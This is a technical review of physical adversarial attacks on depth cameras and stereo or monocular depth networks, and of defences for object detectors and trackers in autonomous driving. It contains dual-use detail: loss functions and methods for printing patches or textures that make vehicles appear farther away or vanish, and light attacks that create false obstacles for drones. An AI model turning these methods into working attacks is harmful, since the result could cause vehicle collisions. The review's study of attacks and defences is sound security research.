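In *Mitigation of Repetitive Pattern Effect of Intel® RealSense™ Depth Cameras D400 Series*, Zhao, Nie and colleagues describe how repeating patterns can accidentally produce false depth in Intel's small stereo cameras. Fences, wire grids and louvres can all cause matching errors. In their depth image of a ventilation louvre, part of the panel appeared closer than it was. They call such false surfaces ghost objects and warn that machines may react to them. They report that the false depth is either too near or invalid, which fits the formula for cameras with lenses only a few centimetres apart.

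Robot builders have found the same fault in another make of camera. In *Wrong depth estimation cased by repetitive patterns*, a discussion on the manufacturer Luxonis's forum, a user reports that the grilles of a fridge and a door appeared much closer than they were. These false obstacles could stop the robots.

One remedy is to compare the best match with the second best. If they are almost equally good, the camera returns no depth for that pixel. When Zhao, Nie and colleagues doubled the required difference between the two, the camera returned empty pixels for the false region on the louvre instead of a false distance. A second user in the Luxonis discussion found that making a similar confidence check much stricter helped a great deal. That user needed only a coarse map of obstacles and could accept the missing pixels. Missing depth is safer than false depth only if the planning software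 treats the empty pixels as unknown, not as free space.

Another setting controls the horizontal spread of the samples that describe each pixel. Widening the spread also removed the false region, probably because the samples then included details that did not repeat.

A projector can resolve the ambiguity between matches without discarding any pixels. The RealSense cameras project an irregular infrared pattern onto the scene, so identical slats look different to the camera. Bright sunlight washes this pattern out, and then even lines printed on a flat surface can produce false depth. More projector power helps, as does a filter that admits the infrared light but blocks much of the visible light. With the filter, false areas disappeared from the depth image of a ribbed camping mat. The pattern also fades with distance, so projection suits an indoor robot better than a car that must measure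 a fence 50 m away.

The third remedy is to add a second viewpoint. Two stereo cameras side by side usually make false matches in different places but give the same depth for the true surface, so software can reject every pixel on which they differ. This requires more computing power and leaves more holes. A second pair with a different baseline should distinguish true matches from false ones even more reliably. With a baseline of 0.30 m, the far match for the fence in the example lies at 19.9 m instead of 10.9 m, while both pairs still give 7 m. A Luxonis employee suggested a related design with a third camera, which would add a diagonal comparison to the horizontal one.

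Zhao, Nie and colleagues show most of these improvements as before-and-after images without error rates, and say that the effect of changing the matching settings depends strongly on the scene. The images are good evidence that each remedy can work, but they don't show how often it does.

### Gaps that make repetition work

A ghost obstacle usually makes a machine stop. To cause a collision, an attacker must instead make something close appear far away. Earlier researchers had done this by adding repeating noise to the entire image, which is impossible with a printed object, so Xing and colleagues tried a patch.

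Plain repetition did not produce a false depth. Researchers inserted a patch with a repeating texture into street scenes from KITTI, a public collection of driving images, and measured its depth with RAFT-Stereo, a widely used stereo network. In their illustrated example, the patch was 7 m away and the network put it at 7.1 m. A likely reason is that a small patch has visible edges, which match in only one way between the two stereo images. A network biased towards continuous surfaces can use these edges to choose among the possible matches for the repeats inside.

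Leaving gaps between the repeats changed the result considerably:

| Pattern on a patch 7 m away | Reported distance |
|---|---|
| Plain repetition | 7.1 m |
| Horizontal gaps | 7.2 m |
| Vertical gaps | 12.7 m |
| Grid of both | 14.1 m |

Vertical gaps matter far more than horizontal ones because the system searches along rows, and a vertical gap interrupts the pattern in that direction. Averaged over gaps of different widths, the grid's effect grew with distance, and a patch at 23 m appeared to be more than 40 m away. The effect was weaker close to the camera, where an error is most dangerous. Xing and colleagues found by experiment that gaps help, but they offer no deeper theory of why.

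They then let the computer design the texture and the gaps together. The software optimises one small element E and fills the patch with identical copies of it. At each step it averages the changes suggested by all the copies and applies the result to the element, so the pattern keeps repeating. The quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{d}_i - d_i)^2 + \alpha L_{\text{entropy}} + \beta L_{\text{tv}}$$

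The first term compares the network's disparity estimates across the patch's N pixels with the patch in place, d̂, and without it, d. The term shrinks as the patch's estimated depth approaches that of whatever is behind it. The factors α and β weight the other two terms.

The entropy term is the average, over all values v in the element, of

$$-v\log v - (1-v)\log(1-v)$$

The entropy term is zero when v is 0 or 1 and largest halfway between, so it pushes each value towards 0 or 1. The last term penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, as in Thys and colleagues' patch. Together, the two terms produce solid dark and light areas with sharp borders, so the gaps become part of the repeated element. The attack became much weaker without the entropy term.

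The benchmark used 40 image pairs from KITTI and five stereo networks. The table shows two of these, DeepPruner and the transformer-based STTR. "Vanished" is the share of the patch's pixels whose disparity was wrong and so small that the pixels appeared several times further away than they were. Xing and colleagues compared their design with two older whole-image attacks, restricted to patches, and with a version that optimised only the texture between fixed gaps.

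| Patch | DeepPruner, vanished | STTR, vanished | STTR, average disparity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereopagnosia | 5.4% | 3.0% | 1.3 pixels |
| Stereoscopic | 8.3% | 4.6% | 1.3 pixels |
| Fixed grid of gaps | 55.4% | 5.2% | 45.3 pixels |
| Texture and gaps together | 97.1% | 92.4% | 69.3 pixels |

The fixed grid changed STTR's estimates greatly, but hardly any pixels counted as vanished. The researchers designed the patches for a distance of 5 m, where the true disparity in the example camera is about 78 pixels. An error of 45 pixels would make such a patch appear about 12 m away, and an error of 69 pixels would make it appear about 45 m away. The joint design therefore seems to make an already serious error large enough for the patch to vanish. The comparison with the older attacks is less informative because, as Xing and colleagues acknowledge, those attacks were not designed as patches.

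The physical evidence is more limited. The researchers printed patches about 0.9 by 1.3 m and photographed them with a phone, moving it sideways between the left and right pictures. The patches generally appeared further away than they were, but the errors were smaller than in the digital tests. The researchers attribute the smaller errors to changes in lighting and the inexact position of the phone.

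They also placed the patches in front of a RealSense D435i, a commercial depth camera from the series that Intel's engineers had studied. The camera produced wrong depths for patches designed against each of the five networks, and also when they rotated a patch. They present these results mainly as images, without success rates, and did not test the patches against defences. The attack can therefore work on a product, but the 97% and 92% figures apply only to digital images.

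### Searching through simple patterns

DepthVanish computes its pattern from a network's internal gradients. Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation*, found that patterns computed this way usually worked poorly on networks other than the one they targeted. They attacked four stages of stereo matching separately, from the first description of the images to the final disparity. Their nine networks gave 72 pairs of targeted and tested networks for each stage. In 85% of pairs, patterns aimed at the first stage caused errors in less than a tenth of the patch. The same was true in every pair for patterns aimed at the last two stages.

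Their alternative, PatchHunter, chooses among ready-made patterns instead of adjusting individual pixels. The patterns vary in nine properties, such as shape, colour, texture, blur, repetition and whether the patch has holes, which gives about 44,000 possible combinations. A second network proposes a combination, the software pastes the resulting patch into stereo images, and the reward is the share of pixels with wrong depth estimates. Over 800 rounds, the network learns to propose combinations that earn higher rewards. PatchHunter needs only the outputs of the victim model or a substitute, so it works as a black-box attack.

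The most effective pattern against each network caused errors in 62% to 90% of the patch. When the researchers tried each of these patterns on the other networks, the errors covered at least 10% of the patch in every case and more than half of it in 60% of cases. Simple patterns evidently transferred much better than computed ones.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to dense holes, repeated blocks and sharp edges, which they say all the best patterns share. But only five of the nine patterns they list have all three properties, and the pattern with the highest score, 90%, has no holes. Their further tests support the weaker claim that each property contributes to the errors. In tests on three networks, they changed one property at a time, and the errors fell each time. Repetition makes the first comparison ambiguous, while holes break the assumption that neighbouring points lie at similar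 depths.

For the physical test, they mounted stereo cameras 30 cm apart on an unmanned ground vehicle and drove it towards two printed patches, from 10 m away to 2 m. One patch had the three properties, and the other was a computed pattern that they had repeated in blocks to strengthen it, because computed patterns had transferred so badly. They ran the recorded images through two recent stereo networks, Mocha and Monster. The table gives the average share of wrong pixels on each patch.

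| Distance | Simple pattern | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 m | 91% | 44% |
| 4–6 m | 67% | 7% |
| 6–8 m | 37% | 4% |
| 8–10 m | 22% | 8% |

The simple pattern caused errors in 70% of its area in normal daylight, 43% in shadow and 41% in noon sunlight. It still worked when rotated by 45 degrees.

However, these percentages can make the effect seem larger than it is. A pixel counts as wrong if its disparity is off by more than 3 pixels and by more than 5%. For the example camera, an object at 7 m that appears to be at 7.5 m meets both conditions. DepthVanish's measure requires the patch to look much further away, while this one also counts smaller errors and errors that make the patch look nearer. The pattern's effect also fell quickly with distance, and 10 m is a short distance for a moving car.

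PatchHunter's pattern for Mocha also visibly distorted the depth computed by three conventional algorithms that involve no learning, so the weakness is not limited to neural networks. Retraining helped only partly. After Liu and colleagues retrained three networks on patches with the three properties, the old patterns caused errors in at most about 5% of the patch, down from more than 70%, but a new search found patterns that caused errors in 29 to 34% of the patch.

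### A car that takes on the depth of its background

If a patch on a car appears infinitely far away, the car's outline remains in the depth map around it. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2025) instead cover the entire car with a texture that makes each part appear at the same depth as the scene around it. They call this a merging attack. The texture does not have to repeat.

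Such a texture has to mislead the system in two images taken from slightly different positions. The software therefore finds a real car in a stereo pair, replaces it with a digital model in the same position, and renders the model separately for each camera. When the researchers instead used the left camera's viewpoint for both images, the texture changed the estimated depth of only 2% of the car's pixels, compared with 57% for the full method.

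The target depth comes from a band around the car's outline. Near the wheels, the road in this band is about as far away as the car, but around the roof the background is usually much further off. The software therefore treats the upper and lower parts separately and minimises

$$L_{\text{merge}} = (\bar{d}_{\text{car}}^{\text{up}} - \bar{d}_{\text{bg}}^{\text{up}})^2 + (\bar{d}_{\text{car}}^{\text{low}} - \bar{d}_{\text{bg}}^{\text{low}})^2$$

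where each d̄ is the average depth of one part of the car or of the background beside it. Two further terms keep the texture smooth and printable, and expectation over transformation varies the lighting.

Zhao, Huai and colleagues measured what share of the car's pixels still stood out clearly in depth from its surroundings. In the CARLA driving simulator, 57 to 79% of an ordinary car's pixels stood out, depending on the stereo network, so 21 to 43% already blended in without any attack. The texture reduced the share that stood out to 6 to 8%, while the better of two earlier stereo attacks reduced it to 41 to 50%.

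The physical test used a 3D-printed model car at 1:30 scale. The researchers took 300 stereo pairs of it with two phones, varying the angle, distance and light. Between 40 and 56% of the plain model's pixels stood out, compared with 7 to 10% with the texture. The attack therefore lost very little of its effect when printed, a better result than in most of the other experiments.

In stereo tests, though, a small model is a poor substitute for a real car. At this scale, KITTI's 54 cm baseline shrinks to 1.8 cm, and it is difficult to place two phones' lenses that close together. If the distance between them is wrong for the scale, the disparities are wrong too. The paper also reports that a car using Baidu's Apollo software hit the camouflaged vehicle in 62 to 76% of runs, but those runs were simulated.

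None of the three physical tests put a pattern on a full-size car and drove another car towards it while that second car ran its own depth software. PatchHunter used full-size patches and a moving vehicle, but ran the stereo networks on recorded images. DepthVanish included a commercial depth camera in its test. The test of the merging attack measured a whole vehicle, though a tiny one.

### Two lights mistaken for one object

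An attacker can also create false matches with light instead of a surface pattern. In *DoubleStar*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021) shone two lights at a stereo camera so that one appeared brighter in the left image and the other in the right. The system matched the two bright spots as a single object and calculated a distance from their positions. The geometry is the same as for the fence, with the two lights in place of two neighbouring bars.

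A second version uses lens flare. Strong light reflects back and forth inside a lens and leaves a faint green spot across the image's centre from the light. If each image has a spot, the system may again match the spots as one object. The attack can work even when the lights are outside the camera's field of view.

The usual check for ambiguity is unlikely to detect either version. A fence produces several equally good matches, but here each image has a conspicuous spot that closely resembles the one in the other image, so the false match can look better than any alternative.

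Zhou and colleagues tested the attack on two stereo cameras, a ZED and a RealSense D415, and on a DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2, a drone that stops or changes course when it detects an obstacle. They produced false obstacles on the drone's display at distances from 0.5 to 16 m. With the lights 7 m away in daylight, the flying drone stopped in front of a false obstacle although the pilot was pushing the control forward. In a mode where the drone steers around obstacles by itself, the attack made it drift off course.

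At night the attack worked from up to 15 m. By day its range against the drone was only 7 or 8 m, and more powerful lights hardly extended it, because the camera's automatic exposure kept the background clearly visible. The attack could fail in ambient light above about 4,000 lux, and direct sunlight is many times brighter than that. The drone flew at only 1 m/s in tests in wind, rain and snow, and a faster one would be harder to follow with the lights. Liu and colleagues state that DoubleStar works reliably only in low light. The daytime flights suggest that this is somewhat too strict, but brighter ambient light does make the attack less effective.

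The RealSense camera's infrared projector helps with louvres but did not stop this attack. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with the projector on, indoors and outdoors, the false obstacle appeared every time. They think the lights washed out the projected pattern, as sunlight does.

A polarising filter did not block light aimed directly at the lens, and a lens hood can reduce only the flare from lamps outside the picture. The researchers suggest that the system could look for saturated spots and treat the depth there as unreliable, but they did not test this. They think the attack might fail if the vehicle also has lidar, but software that brakes whenever any one sensor detects an obstacle would still brake for the false obstacle.

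### Patches against a single camera

A system with a single camera can't mismatch two images, but a printed pattern can still imitate or disrupt the cues its network has learned to use to estimate depth. Yamanaka and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks*, claim to be the first to carry out such an attack in real scenes. They argue that these networks depend too much on features such as colour, vertical position and shadows. They designed their patches to change the estimated depth only in and around the area the patches covered.

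*Physical Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation with Optimal Adversarial Patches* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to vehicles. The software searches for the best area to cover while keeping the patch small, and blends the pattern with an inconspicuous style. It also uses expectation over transformation to vary size, rotation and colour, according to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022).

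Cheng and colleagues found that a patch covering a ninth of a vehicle's rear caused an average depth error of more than 6 m. They also tested a three-dimensional object detector, a system that locates objects in space. On three routes with a real vehicle, the share of video frames in which the detector found the vehicle fell from 90.7% to 5.2%. This is stronger physical evidence than there is for any of the stereo patches, because it comes from a full-size vehicle on the road and measures whether the system still detects it.

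Later work tried to affect the entire object. In *APARATE*, Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023) call the patches of Yamanaka's and Cheng's teams weak because they change the depth only where they cover the object, whereas APARATE makes the whole object disappear from the depth map. That describes the depth maps fairly, but Cheng and colleagues' road tests suggest that a local error can be enough to defeat a detector that relies on depth.

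In their next attack, *SAAM* (2023), Guesmi and Hanif disguise the patch and report a mean error of almost 60% over almost the entire target. *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches* (2024) also optimises the patch's outline, and reports an average error of 18 m, affecting more than 98% of the target car. These figures can't be ranked without the true distances. An error of 6 m nearly doubles the estimated distance to a car 7 m away, but adds only a tenth if the car is 60 m away.

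Flat patches also tend to fail when the viewpoint changes. *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) therefore optimised a texture for the surface of a three-dimensional object, as in the vehicle camouflage meant to fool detectors. When Zhao, Huai and colleagues put that texture on a simulated car, the stereo system still measured the car's depth. A second camera is therefore an obstacle to attacks designed for a single camera, although it introduces the matching errors described above.

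In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025) used projected light instead of print. They projected each candidate pattern onto the real object, measured the result through a real camera, and used the most successful candidates to produce new ones. Parts of the objects disappeared from the estimated scene. Testing on the real object avoids the loss of effectiveness when a pattern developed in simulation is used in the real world, but it requires repeated access to the object and a projector that stays in place.

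### The painted wall

In the best-known demonstration of false depth, a Tesla Model Y drove through a lightweight wall that was painted to look like the road ahead and had no computed pattern on it. The YouTube presenter and engineer Mark Rober published a video of the test in March 2025. The Tesla was using Autopilot, the company's older driver-assistance system. A car equipped with lidar stopped in front of the same wall.

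The painting supplied many of the depth cues that a single image can offer, such as converging road edges and a horizon at the right height. It could not reproduce the way nearby objects on a real road grow in the image much faster than distant ones as a car moves forward, because everything on a flat wall grows at the same rate. Software that compares successive frames could in principle detect the difference, and so could a stereo pair, if the paint has enough detail to match.

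Critics pointed out that Autopilot appeared to switch off just before the impact. This bears on who or what was in control at that moment, but it doesn't explain the failure to brake. At about 40 mph (64 km/h), the car needed about 20 m to stop at a deceleration of 8 m/s², and it covered less than 18 m in a second. If Autopilot switched off within the last second, the car was already too close to stop in time.

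A stronger objection is that Rober did not test Full Self-Driving, Tesla's newer software. Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, repeated the test with Full Self-Driving later that month. A Model Y with an older onboard computer did not react to the painted wall, and the driver had to brake. A Cybertruck with newer hardware and software detected the wall and stopped. Rober's result therefore doesn't apply to all Teslas, but the absence of Full Self-Driving doesn't fully explain it either.

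Others objected that Luminar, a lidar manufacturer, had supplied the competing car. That is a reason to want an independent comparison, but Paul's test provides only part of one because it did not include a lidar car. They also objected that drivers do not meet painted walls on real roads. That is true, but it concerns how likely the situation is, not whether the camera system misjudged it.

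## Defences against printed patterns

The camera records a printed pattern that attacks an object detector as an ordinary, well-exposed part of the scene, so repairing flare or changing the shutter doesn't help. Rejecting doubtful stereo matches protects the distance estimate but not the object's label. The defence has to be in the detector or the software around it.

*IPG* (2025), a paper on generating patches for training, sorts such defences into three groups: training the detector on attacked images, finding and removing the patch before detection, and certified methods, which come with a mathematical guarantee. The fairest test of a defence is an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and optimises the pattern against it. A defence tested only against older patterns may fail against an adaptive attack.

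### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training puts an attack inside the training process. The detector's weights θ are the solution of

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

For each training image x with correct boxes y, an inner attack searches for the change δ that most increases the detector's error L. An outer update then adjusts the detector's weights to reduce L on the altered image. As the detector improves, old attacks stop working and the inner attack must find new ones.

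Running an attack on every training image takes a lot of computation. In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) trained a Faster R-CNN detector this way as a comparison for their own method, with 30 attack steps per image. They made ten passes through COCO, a collection of about 118,000 everyday photographs, and each pass took 32 hours on ten graphics cards. Average precision rose only from 14.4% to 18.6% on images with a patch of 100 × 100 pixels, and fell from 49.0% to 40.2% on clean images.

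*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) got much better results. It puts a square patch, with sides 28% as long as the box's diagonal, in about half of the training boxes. The patch's position within the box is random because the detector could otherwise learn to use the patch as a clue to where the box is. *PBCAT* divides each patch into 64 smaller squares and keeps the 32 where changes affect the error most. It also adds faint noise to the whole image, changing each colour value by at most 4 out of 255. A single backward calculation through the network gives the next change to both the attack and the weights, which avoids a long separate search. Training took 44 hours on eight graphics cards.

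The table shows Faster R-CNN's average precision in detecting people, where a higher value means a better defence. The attacker had full access to the trained detector. The attacks are, in order, Thys and colleagues' patch, Hu and colleagues' repeating clothing texture, and AdvCaT, a later texture that resembles ordinary camouflage. Software rendered both textures on a digital person.

| Training | Clean photographs | Patch | Repeating texture | Camouflage texture |
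|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| With faint noise only (AdvOD) | 95.9% | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

PBCAT's training included no clothing textures, so its robustness carried over to a different kind of attack. Much of this robustness seems to come from the faint noise. When Li and colleagues trained with square patches alone, average precision was 35.4% against the patch, slightly worse than with ordinary training, and below 2% against both textures. Adding the noise raised it to 72.8% against the patch and to about 20 to 25% against the textures. The rest of the gain came from choosing the most sensitive small squares. Doubling the width of the training patches roughly halved average precision against the repeating texture, perhaps because larger patches hide too much of the object for the detector to learn from.

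The benefit was less consistent on other detectors. For DN-DETR, which uses a transformer, PBCAT raised average precision against the patch from 2.4% to 56.3%, but only to 16.8% against the repeating texture. For FCOS, it reached 58.0% against the patch, about 4 points above the 53.9% from ordinary training. Li and colleagues present this result as a 28-point lead over noise-only training. They did not train any YOLO detector, although many published patches target that family. The method starts from a network already adversarially trained on a large image collection, and no such network was available for YOLO.

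These are white-box results. To test transfer, Li and colleagues computed two other kinds of patch against an ordinary Faster R-CNN and used them on the PBCAT version, which kept an average precision of 90.9% against one and 86.3% against the other. This is a strong defence against an attacker who can't inspect the detector.

The evidence from real cameras is more limited. In four videos of people in patterned clothes, the PBCAT detector found the wearer in most frames, but the paper gives no detection rate. Li and colleagues argue that digital tests are sufficient because patterns generally lose strength when printed. The T-shirt experiments are consistent with this argument, but it doesn't show how the detector performs on ordinary scenes outside the test photographs. They report that PBCAT slightly lowers accuracy on clean images but don't give the figure for COCO's 80 classes.

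### Finding and removing the patch

Retraining a detector is not always possible, for example when a supplier delivers it as a finished product. Liu and colleagues therefore leave the detector unchanged and remove the patch from its input. A separate network marks each pixel as patch or background. A second step completes the marked shape, and the software blacks out that area before passing the image to the detector.

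The second step is useful because the segmenter may miss part of the patch. If the patch is a square with sides of s pixels, the software covers every square M of that size that satisfies

$$\frac{d_H(\hat{M}, M)}{s^2} \le \gamma$$

where M̂ is the segmenter's map and d_H counts the pixels on which the two differ. If the true patch meets this condition, the software is certain to cover all of it. With s = 100 and a tolerance γ of 0.3, for example, the segmenter could get 3,000 pixels wrong. The software tries several sizes and gradually raises γ until it finds a matching square or reaches a maximum, at which point it assumes that there is no patch.

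An attacker who knows the remover can treat it and the detector as one network. If r is the cleaned image and S the detector's score for the object, the effect of a change to the original image x is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial S}{\partial r}\cdot\frac{\partial r}{\partial x}$$

The pattern must then both lower the object's score and keep the segmenter from marking the patch. The segmenter makes a yes-or-no decision for each pixel, which gives the optimiser no gradient to follow. A careless tester can mistake the resulting failure of the attack for robustness. Attackers usually get around the missing gradient by computing the output with the real decision and the gradient with a smooth approximation. For a simpler remover, they can even compute the gradient as if the cleaned image were identical to the original.

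Liu and colleagues tested several defences both ways on COCO, with patches of 100 × 100 pixels:

| Defence | Clean images | Attacker ignores the defence | Attacker targets the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| JPEG compression | 45.6% | 37.2% | 18.0% |
| Smoothing the whole image | 46.0% | 38.1% | 17.5% |
| Smoothing areas of sharp contrast (LGS) | 42.7% | 35.2% | 15.9% |
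| Segment and Complete | 49.0% | 45.0% | 44.0% |

The three simple filters lost nearly all their benefit, while Segment and Complete lost only one point. Its robustness came mainly from adversarial training, in which the segmenter was trained against attacks on itself. This raised the last figure to 40.5%, from 18.7% with a segmenter trained only on ready-made patches. Completing the shape added the remaining 3.5 points.

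Liu and colleagues also tested the defence on 138 photographs of real printed patches, which were meant to make a detector report objects that weren't there. The attack succeeded in 11 photographs (7.97%) without the defence and 3 (2.17%) with it. With so few successes, this is weak evidence either way.

### Later tests of patch removers

Defences often do worse when someone other than their designers attacks them. Li and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on ten defences that don't retrain the detector on attacked images, including Segment and Complete. Average precision for people was 96.2% on clean photographs and fell to 37.3% with Thys and colleagues' patch and no defence. Segment and Complete raised it to 57.1%, recovering about a third of the loss, whereas it recovered 86% in its designers' own adaptive test. Part of the difference may come from the different patches and photographs.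 Jedi, another remover, scored 64.4%, although Li and colleagues name Segment and Complete as the best in their text. LGS scored 24.1%, worse than no defence. None of the ten kept average precision above 6% against either clothing texture.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine defences of this general type using 13 attacks and 11 detectors. In the main comparison, the attacker knew the detector but did not try to get around the defence. Without a defence, average precision for people was 30.7%. Segment and Complete raised it to 60.9%, while the newer NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard all reached about 76%. NutNet, which uses a generative model to find areas unlike ordinary images, was the most dependable of the three. Its worst result for any detector was 55.8%, compared with 20.6% for Segment and Complete. PAD needed about 30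 seconds per image, which is too slow for a moving car.

NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet, which was only average at this, had the lowest attack success rate. A test that only measures how accurately defences locate patches can therefore wrongly rank how well they preserve detection.

The newer removers may perform worse under adaptive attack. With Faster R-CNN, NAPGuard averaged 85.8% in this benchmark but 47.0% in Li and colleagues' adaptive test. The attacks differed, so the gap doesn't exactly measure the effect of adaptation, but Zheng and colleagues also conclude that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defences. They found that complex or partly random defences held up relatively well, as did those based on properties that all patches share. Randomness forces the attacker to find a pattern that works against many versions of the defence at once.

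Zheng and colleagues also photographed 30 printed patches with a phone. The defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of straight ahead, with average precision 30 to 50% lower than at other angles. The patch appears largest in the image from this direction, which is also how a car sees a person walking towards it.

*DisPatch* (2025) regenerates the image with a diffusion model, a network that produces realistic pictures. It aims to turn the patch into harmless content instead of blanking it out. The paper reports strong robustness to adaptive attacks, but *Segment and Complete* did too, so an independent test would be more convincing.

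### A guarantee from half-images

Certified defences aim to prove that no pattern within stated limits can hide an object. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) does this without having to find the patch.

For example, a car might extend from pixel 300 to pixel 600 in an image 930 pixels wide, with a patch on its side from 510 to 570. ObjectSeeker divides the image with 30 vertical lines, one every 30 pixels. At each line it blacks out everything to the right and runs an ordinary detector on the rest, then does the same with the left side blacked out. When everything to the right of pixel 510 is blacked out, the rest of the image contains 70% of the car and none of the patch. If the detector finds the car in that part, it will do so whatever the patch shows.

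The software does the same with thirty horizontal lines, for a total of 120 half-images. Many of these produce a box for the same car, so the software has to merge the boxes. It also runs the detector on the whole image and drops any half-image box if a whole-image box of the same class covers more than 60% of it. It then combines the remaining boxes that overlap closely.

Merging gives the attacker another opportunity. The patch could create a false box in the whole image that causes the software to drop the good one. But that false box must itself cover part of the car. If b is the half-image box, g the car's true box and τ the 60% limit, it covers a share of the car greater than

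$$\frac{\tau\,|b| - |b \setminus g|}{|g|}$$

where the bars stand for area and b \ g is the part of b outside the car. In the example, b fits the visible 70% of the car exactly, so the share is 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%. Whatever the attacker prints, the output contains a box labelled "car" that covers more than 42% of it.

To certify an object, Xiang and colleagues repeat this check for every possible position of the patch. If the check fails at even one position, the object isn't certified, although the failure doesn't prove that an attack exists. The table gives the share of objects certified with the detector YOLOR against one square patch that fills 1% of the image. "Far" means that the patch is more than a tenth of the image's width and height away from the object. VOC is another collection of everyday photographs, and KITTI contains driving scenes.

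| Images | Patch far from the object | Patch near it | Patch on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| COCO | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| KITTI | 82.3% | 48.9% | 10.3% |

The last column is the relevant one for a sticker on a sign or a board on someone's chest, because an attacker who can choose any position will choose one on the object. In that column, the guarantee covers only about 10% of objects in driving scenes, though this is still far more than the 0.7% covered by DetectorGuard, the earlier certified method.

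The certificate in this table is also weak, because an object counts as found if the box covers any part of it. This is why the 82.3% for KITTI can exceed the 80% of objects that the detector finds under the normal, stricter rule. On VOC, Xiang and colleagues averaged the certified share over increasingly strict requirements for how much of the object the box must cover, and got about 35% for far patches and 4% for patches on the object. A box around one corner of a car may be enough to make an approaching vehicle slow down, but it is a poor basis for steering around the car.

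In an image of 1,280 × 720 pixels, a square patch that covers 1% is 96 pixels wide. With the focal length of 720 pixels used earlier, the 40 cm board that Thys and colleagues tested is that wide at 3 m, so it would be within the limit at 3 m or more. Larger patches hardly affect the certificates for objects some distance away, but they steadily reduce those for objects they cover. Small objects are also a problem, because nearly half of the objects in COCO fill less than 1% of the image, and a 1% patch could hide them completely, even from a person.

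The method also assumes a single patch. For two patches, the software must combine masks in pairs, which requires hundreds of detector runs even with far fewer lines. In a small test with two patches of 0.5% each, the method certified 51.7% of objects far from both patches and 5.1% of those with a patch on them.

Accuracy on clean images drops by only about one percentage point, so the main drawback is the amount of computation. The full version runs the detector 121 times per image. With ten lines in each direction instead of 30, it took 771 milliseconds per image on one graphics card and 117 on eight. Halving the image width as well reduced the eight-card time to 40 milliseconds, or 25 frames per second, with almost no loss in the certified share for far patches. Using eight graphics cards for one camera may be acceptable for analysing recorded video, but it is a lot of hardware for a car.

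The certificates are too pessimistic in allowing the attacker to set every pixel of the patch freely, including to colours and details that wouldn't survive printing and a camera lens. They cover only attacks that hide objects, not those that create false ones.

### Patterns that cover the object

Removal and masking both work only if enough of the object remains visible without the pattern. A patterned T-shirt may leave enough, since splitting the image horizontally at the waist produces a half-image with only the legs, which a detector might still recognise as a person. A full set of patterned clothes or a wrapped car leaves almost nothing. Any half-image that excludes the pattern also excludes the object, so ObjectSeeker can't certify it. A perfect remover would black out the whole car, leaving nothing for the detector to find, although Liu and colleagues point out that the remover's map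 of the pattern could still trigger an alert.

Adversarial training doesn't have this limitation because the detector learns to recognise the object despite the pattern. It is the only one of the three approaches with good results against clothing in these tests, but it offers no guarantee. Li and colleagues tested clothing textures but not vehicle textures, so PBCAT's effectiveness against a camouflaged car is unknown.

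| | Adversarial training | Patch removal | Certified masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | PBCAT | Segment and Complete | ObjectSeeker |
| Result against an informed attacker with a patch | 77.6% average precision | 57.1% average precision | 10–18% of objects certified with a patch on them |
| Result against full-body textures | 56–60% average precision | Below 1% | No guarantee |
| Main weakness | New or stronger attacks | Patterns optimised against the remover | Large patches, several patches, patches on small objects |
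| Extra work per image | None | One more network | About 120 more detector runs |

The first two columns come from the same test of Faster R-CNN on people. The certified share isn't comparable with them, because it is a minimum that holds for every possible pattern, while average precision measures performance against the particular patterns the researchers tried.

ObjectSeeker accepts any detector, so a designer could run it with one trained by PBCAT. ObjectSeeker's half-images would protect against a small patch beside an object, and PBCAT's training would help when a texture covers the object itself. Neither team tested this combination, which would still need ObjectSeeker's extra detector runs.

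## From a missed detection to a wrong action

A pattern that defeats every defence still changes only the detector's output for individual frames. The car acts on the output of later software: a tracker that links detections over time, a planner that chooses a path and speed, and a controller that steers and brakes. These stages can compensate for a detection error or make it worse, so fooling the detector in the same share of frames can cause a crash in one system and have no effect in another.

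### How tracks outlast missed detections

A tracker typically starts a track once the detector has found an object in H consecutive frames, and drops the track after R consecutive misses. Until then, it predicts the object's position from its last known position and speed.

To erase an object that already has a track, an attack must therefore cause R misses in a row. If the detector misses the object in each frame with probability p, independently of the other frames, a given run of R frames consists entirely of misses with probability

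$$P = p^R$$

If the tracker drops a track after ten consecutive misses, an attack that works in 80% of frames has an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of erasing the object in any given ten frames. At 98%, the chance is 82%. Over a longer sequence, however, even the 80% attack produces its first run of ten misses after 42 frames on average, or 1.4 seconds at 30 frames per second, so it could still erase the object during an ordinary approach. If the tracker waits for 60 consecutive misses, the average rises to about 30 hours.

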